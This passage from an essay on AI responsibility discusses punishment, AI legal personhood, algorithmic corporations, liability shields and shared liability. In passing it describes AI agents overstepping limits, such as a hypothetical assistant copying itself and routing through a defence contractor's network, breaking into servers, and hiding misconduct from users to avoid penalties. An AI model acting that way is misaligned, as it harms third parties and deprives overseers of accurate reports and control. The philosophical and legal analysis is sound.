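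*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports a more sceptical view, that groups have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If that's right, the comparison with groups supports treating an AI system as responsible when this is useful, as the law does with companies, but it doesn't show that the system deserves blame.

List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on the responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability fills a gap only if there is an independent reason to hold the recipient responsible. That seems right about blame, but a company can agree to pay for damage it isn't to blame for, as insurers do.

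### What would punishment achieve?

Sparrow thought a machine couldn't be responsible because nobody could punish something that can't suffer. How much this matters depends on what punishment is for. If it is meant to give wrongdoers the suffering they deserve, his objection holds for any system that can't suffer. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system can. If punishment is meant to keep people safe, they can do that without blaming the agent, by switching it off, removing its tools or retraining it, just as they can repair a faulty lift without blaming it.

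Deterrence is the best argument for punishing AI agents. Arbel and colleagues point out that deterrence doesn't require feelings. If a sanction would set back an agent's goals more than the harmful act would advance them, a competent agent should refrain from the act. Fines affect what companies do, even though companies don't have feelings either.

But a fine on a company works because it costs managers and shareholders money. If an agent's owner tops up its account, a fine on the agent is really a fine on the owner. To be deterred, the agent also needs a goal that lasts until the penalty arrives. If the only goal of Alice's assistant is to get a place in the class by morning, a fine next month won't deter it. Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote no better when success would bring about outcomes the models had ranked highly, which is a reason to doubt that current models respond much to consequences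 outside the task. (Losing computing power halfway through a task might affect them more.) An agent that did respond to penalties could also try to avoid them by hiding what it had done, as people do.

Blame has uses besides punishment. A person who accepts it may apologise, repair the damage and become easier to trust. An AI agent that could do these things might be responsible even if it couldn't suffer, although many people would still feel that something was missing.

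### Persons without morals

The law can make something a person without settling any of this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and recombine. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. An AI system could likewise have the duty to pay for damage without the right to vote.

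Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no human to sue. Maritime law has dealt with a similar problem. Shipowners can be far away or hidden behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and, if nobody pays the claim, sell it to compensate the injured party. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software in the same way.

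The comparison fits the agent's money better than its software. A ship is valuable and can be in only one place, so its owners have a strong reason to appear in court and get it back. An agent's software may be worth little and have copies elsewhere, and if the agent has no owner, there is nobody to pressure. An injured person could collect only what was in the account.

Any scheme for making an AI agent answer for its own actions needs a way to identify the agent, something the agent can lose, and someone who can enforce the loss. Identifying the agent is harder than it sounds. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, set in 2030, someone lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's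 network. Some of the agents no longer exist, nobody claims the one that approved the connection, and it isn't clear how many agents there were.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two things the law might need to know:

- Thin identity connects each action to a human who can be held to account.
- Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with fairly stable goals, so that a sanction reaches the one that misbehaved.

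They propose to provide both through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its secure digital certificate. The certificate would be traceable to the owners, which would provide thin identity. Under current Delaware law, by contrast, a corporation's directors must be human.

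Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. AI managers need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so they would share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their money and disappear. The first part of this argument assumes that AI agents have lasting goals, and there isn't much evidence of that yet. The second part doesn't need that assumption, but it relies on A-corps going bankrupt, and a bankrupt A-corp can't fully compensate the people it has injured.

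### The liability shield

Joanna Bryson, who compared robots to servants, opposes AI personhood. Her *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018) recommends a 2017 paper she wrote with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant. They accept that a legal system could make robots persons, since it can make almost anything a person, but argue that it shouldn't, because there is no moral need to and robots with legal personhood may be impossible to hold to account in practice. This happened with some earlier artificial persons, which either had no money to meet their duties or had money that nobody could make them pay.

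The International Tin Council shows how this can happen. Governments set it up by treaty to support the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the governments, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the Council alone because it was a separate legal person. The creditors later got part of their money in a settlement. A company like Y could do something similar by making each assistant a legal person with £100 in its account. Z would then win its case against Alice's assistant but collect only £100.

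In reply, List argues that making an AI system a person needn't release anyone from responsibility, just as making a company a person doesn't release directors who do wrong. Waltermann points out that lawmakers can hold the AI and the humans liable together. Under the A-corp proposal, owners could still be responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Lawmakers could also require insurance, which Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) suggests for people who let their agents speak in public.

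So the shield can be avoided, but mostly through insurance and the owner's liability. Lawmakers could require both without making the agent a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified legal persons. I think this is the better choice for an agent like Alice's. Personhood would be more useful for an agent that really has no owner, provided it has money or insurance.

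### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one long-term option, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The roboticist Noel Sharkey complained that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines, and in 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea. The Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament said AI systems didn't need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

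Some American states have passed laws against giving AI legal personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) traces the first to Idaho, which in 2022 denied personhood to AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects. The law's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A 2023 bill in North Dakota would have denied personhood to corporations too, but legislators turned it into a general definition of "person". In Ohio, a bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from owning property.

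*Legal Personhood of Potential People* draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, and concludes that these states use genetics as their standard for personhood. By that standard, an AI system could meet all of List's conditions and still not qualify. Liebman objects that the laws still treat companies as persons, although companies aren't human either. This could also make the bans easy to get around. Linda Halsey, whom Liebman cites, has argued that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI. An A-corp might be lawful in Idaho because the person is the company, not the AI systems running it.

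### Artefact, minor, individual

Personhood could also come in stages. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, imagines people treating an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. He gives no criteria for moving from one stage to the next. He suggests extending responsibility to AI agents where tracing it to humans becomes impractical, but this is a poor reason to move an agent to a later stage, because failing to find the responsible human doesn't make the agent responsible.

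The table gives one way to fill in the criteria.

| Status | Evidence that would justify it | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact | No good evidence of final goals of its own | The developer, deployer or user |
| Minor | Final goals that last from task to task, and some unreliable response to moral reasons | Whoever is in charge of it |
| Responsible individual | Reliable response to moral reasons in new situations, accurate explanations, and enough continuity to make amends | The agent, along with any human at fault |

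The first step wouldn't release the people in charge from responsibility, just as people remain responsible for their dogs and small children. English law once had a useful standard for the second step. Until 1998, courts presumed that a child aged ten to thirteen could not commit a crime, and the prosecution had to prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong and not just naughty. In a 1995 House of Lords case, a twelve-year-old had held a motorcycle's handlebars while another boy tried to force the lock with a crowbar. He ran away when the police came, but that wasn't enough to prove he knew the act was seriously wrong, because a child will also run from a telling-off. Similarly, an agent that hides a break-in from its user may have learned only that users stop agents that break into things.

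An agent would provide better evidence by protecting strangers when no rule mentions them, when it expects nobody to check, and when doing so means failing at its task. Researchers would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model. They would also need to compare the agent's explanations with records of what produced its behaviour, since the explanations could be as unreliable as those of the participants in the police-chief study.

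Developers' control over agents is another obstacle. A developer that can rewrite an agent's values has a power over it that no employer has over an employee. It would be strange to hold the agent solely responsible for a character that the developer could have corrected. But developers have good reasons to keep the power to retrain agents and switch them off, since it is one of the main protections people have against a dangerous agent. As long as developers keep that power, they have a continuing responsibility to use it well.

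### Sharing without dividing

If an AI agent became a responsible individual, the humans involved would still be responsible, just as someone who hires a contract killer is still responsible for the murder. Their blame wouldn't shrink because the agent shared it. If two people lift a stolen safe that neither could lift alone, each is fully to blame for the theft, and a third thief wouldn't make either of them less to blame. The agent and the humans may also be to blame for different things. An agent could be to blame for breaking into a server, and its developer for releasing it after tests had shown that it did such things.

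Compensation, unlike blame, is a fixed sum, but the law can still make several people liable for all of it. This is called solidary liability in the Principles of European Tort Law, a set of model rules by legal scholars that Waltermann cites. If Z lost £90,000 and both the agent and its developer were liable for the whole loss, Z could claim the £90,000 from either of them, though not twice. If the agent had no money, the developer would still be liable for the full amount. The rules divide liability only when there is a reasonable basis for attributing part of the damage to each. They also cover cases where someone is responsible for a helper who is also liable, and a deployer with a responsible agent would be in a similar position.

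List compares developers to parents, who help to make their children what they are but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He thinks humans answer for an AI system's actions only so far as they operated it, authorised it or designed it. This leaves most developers and deployers with something to answer for, since designing and authorising are what they do. To release them from blame, as the parents of an adult are released, all of these would have to be true:

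1. The agent was a responsible individual, and not merely independent.
2. It chose the harmful act for its own reasons. The act was not what the human had asked for, nor the result of a known fault.
3. The human took reasonable care before letting it act, and told others about the dangers they needed to know of.
4. The human no longer had the power to supervise, correct or stop it, and had given up that power responsibly.

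The third condition concerns the humans' own conduct, which a court can examine whatever the agent's status. According to Blycha and colleagues, California filed a suit on 16 November 2026 alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. If the allegation is true, it would still be true if the agents had been moral agents.

Release from liability should also require that the agent or an insurer can pay. Even then, a deployer might have to pay for what the agent did on the job, as employers do for employees who are fully responsible adults. The deployer's best defence would be that the agent had abandoned the work to pursue a purpose of its own, as Morrisons argued about Skelton when its employees brought claims over his leak.
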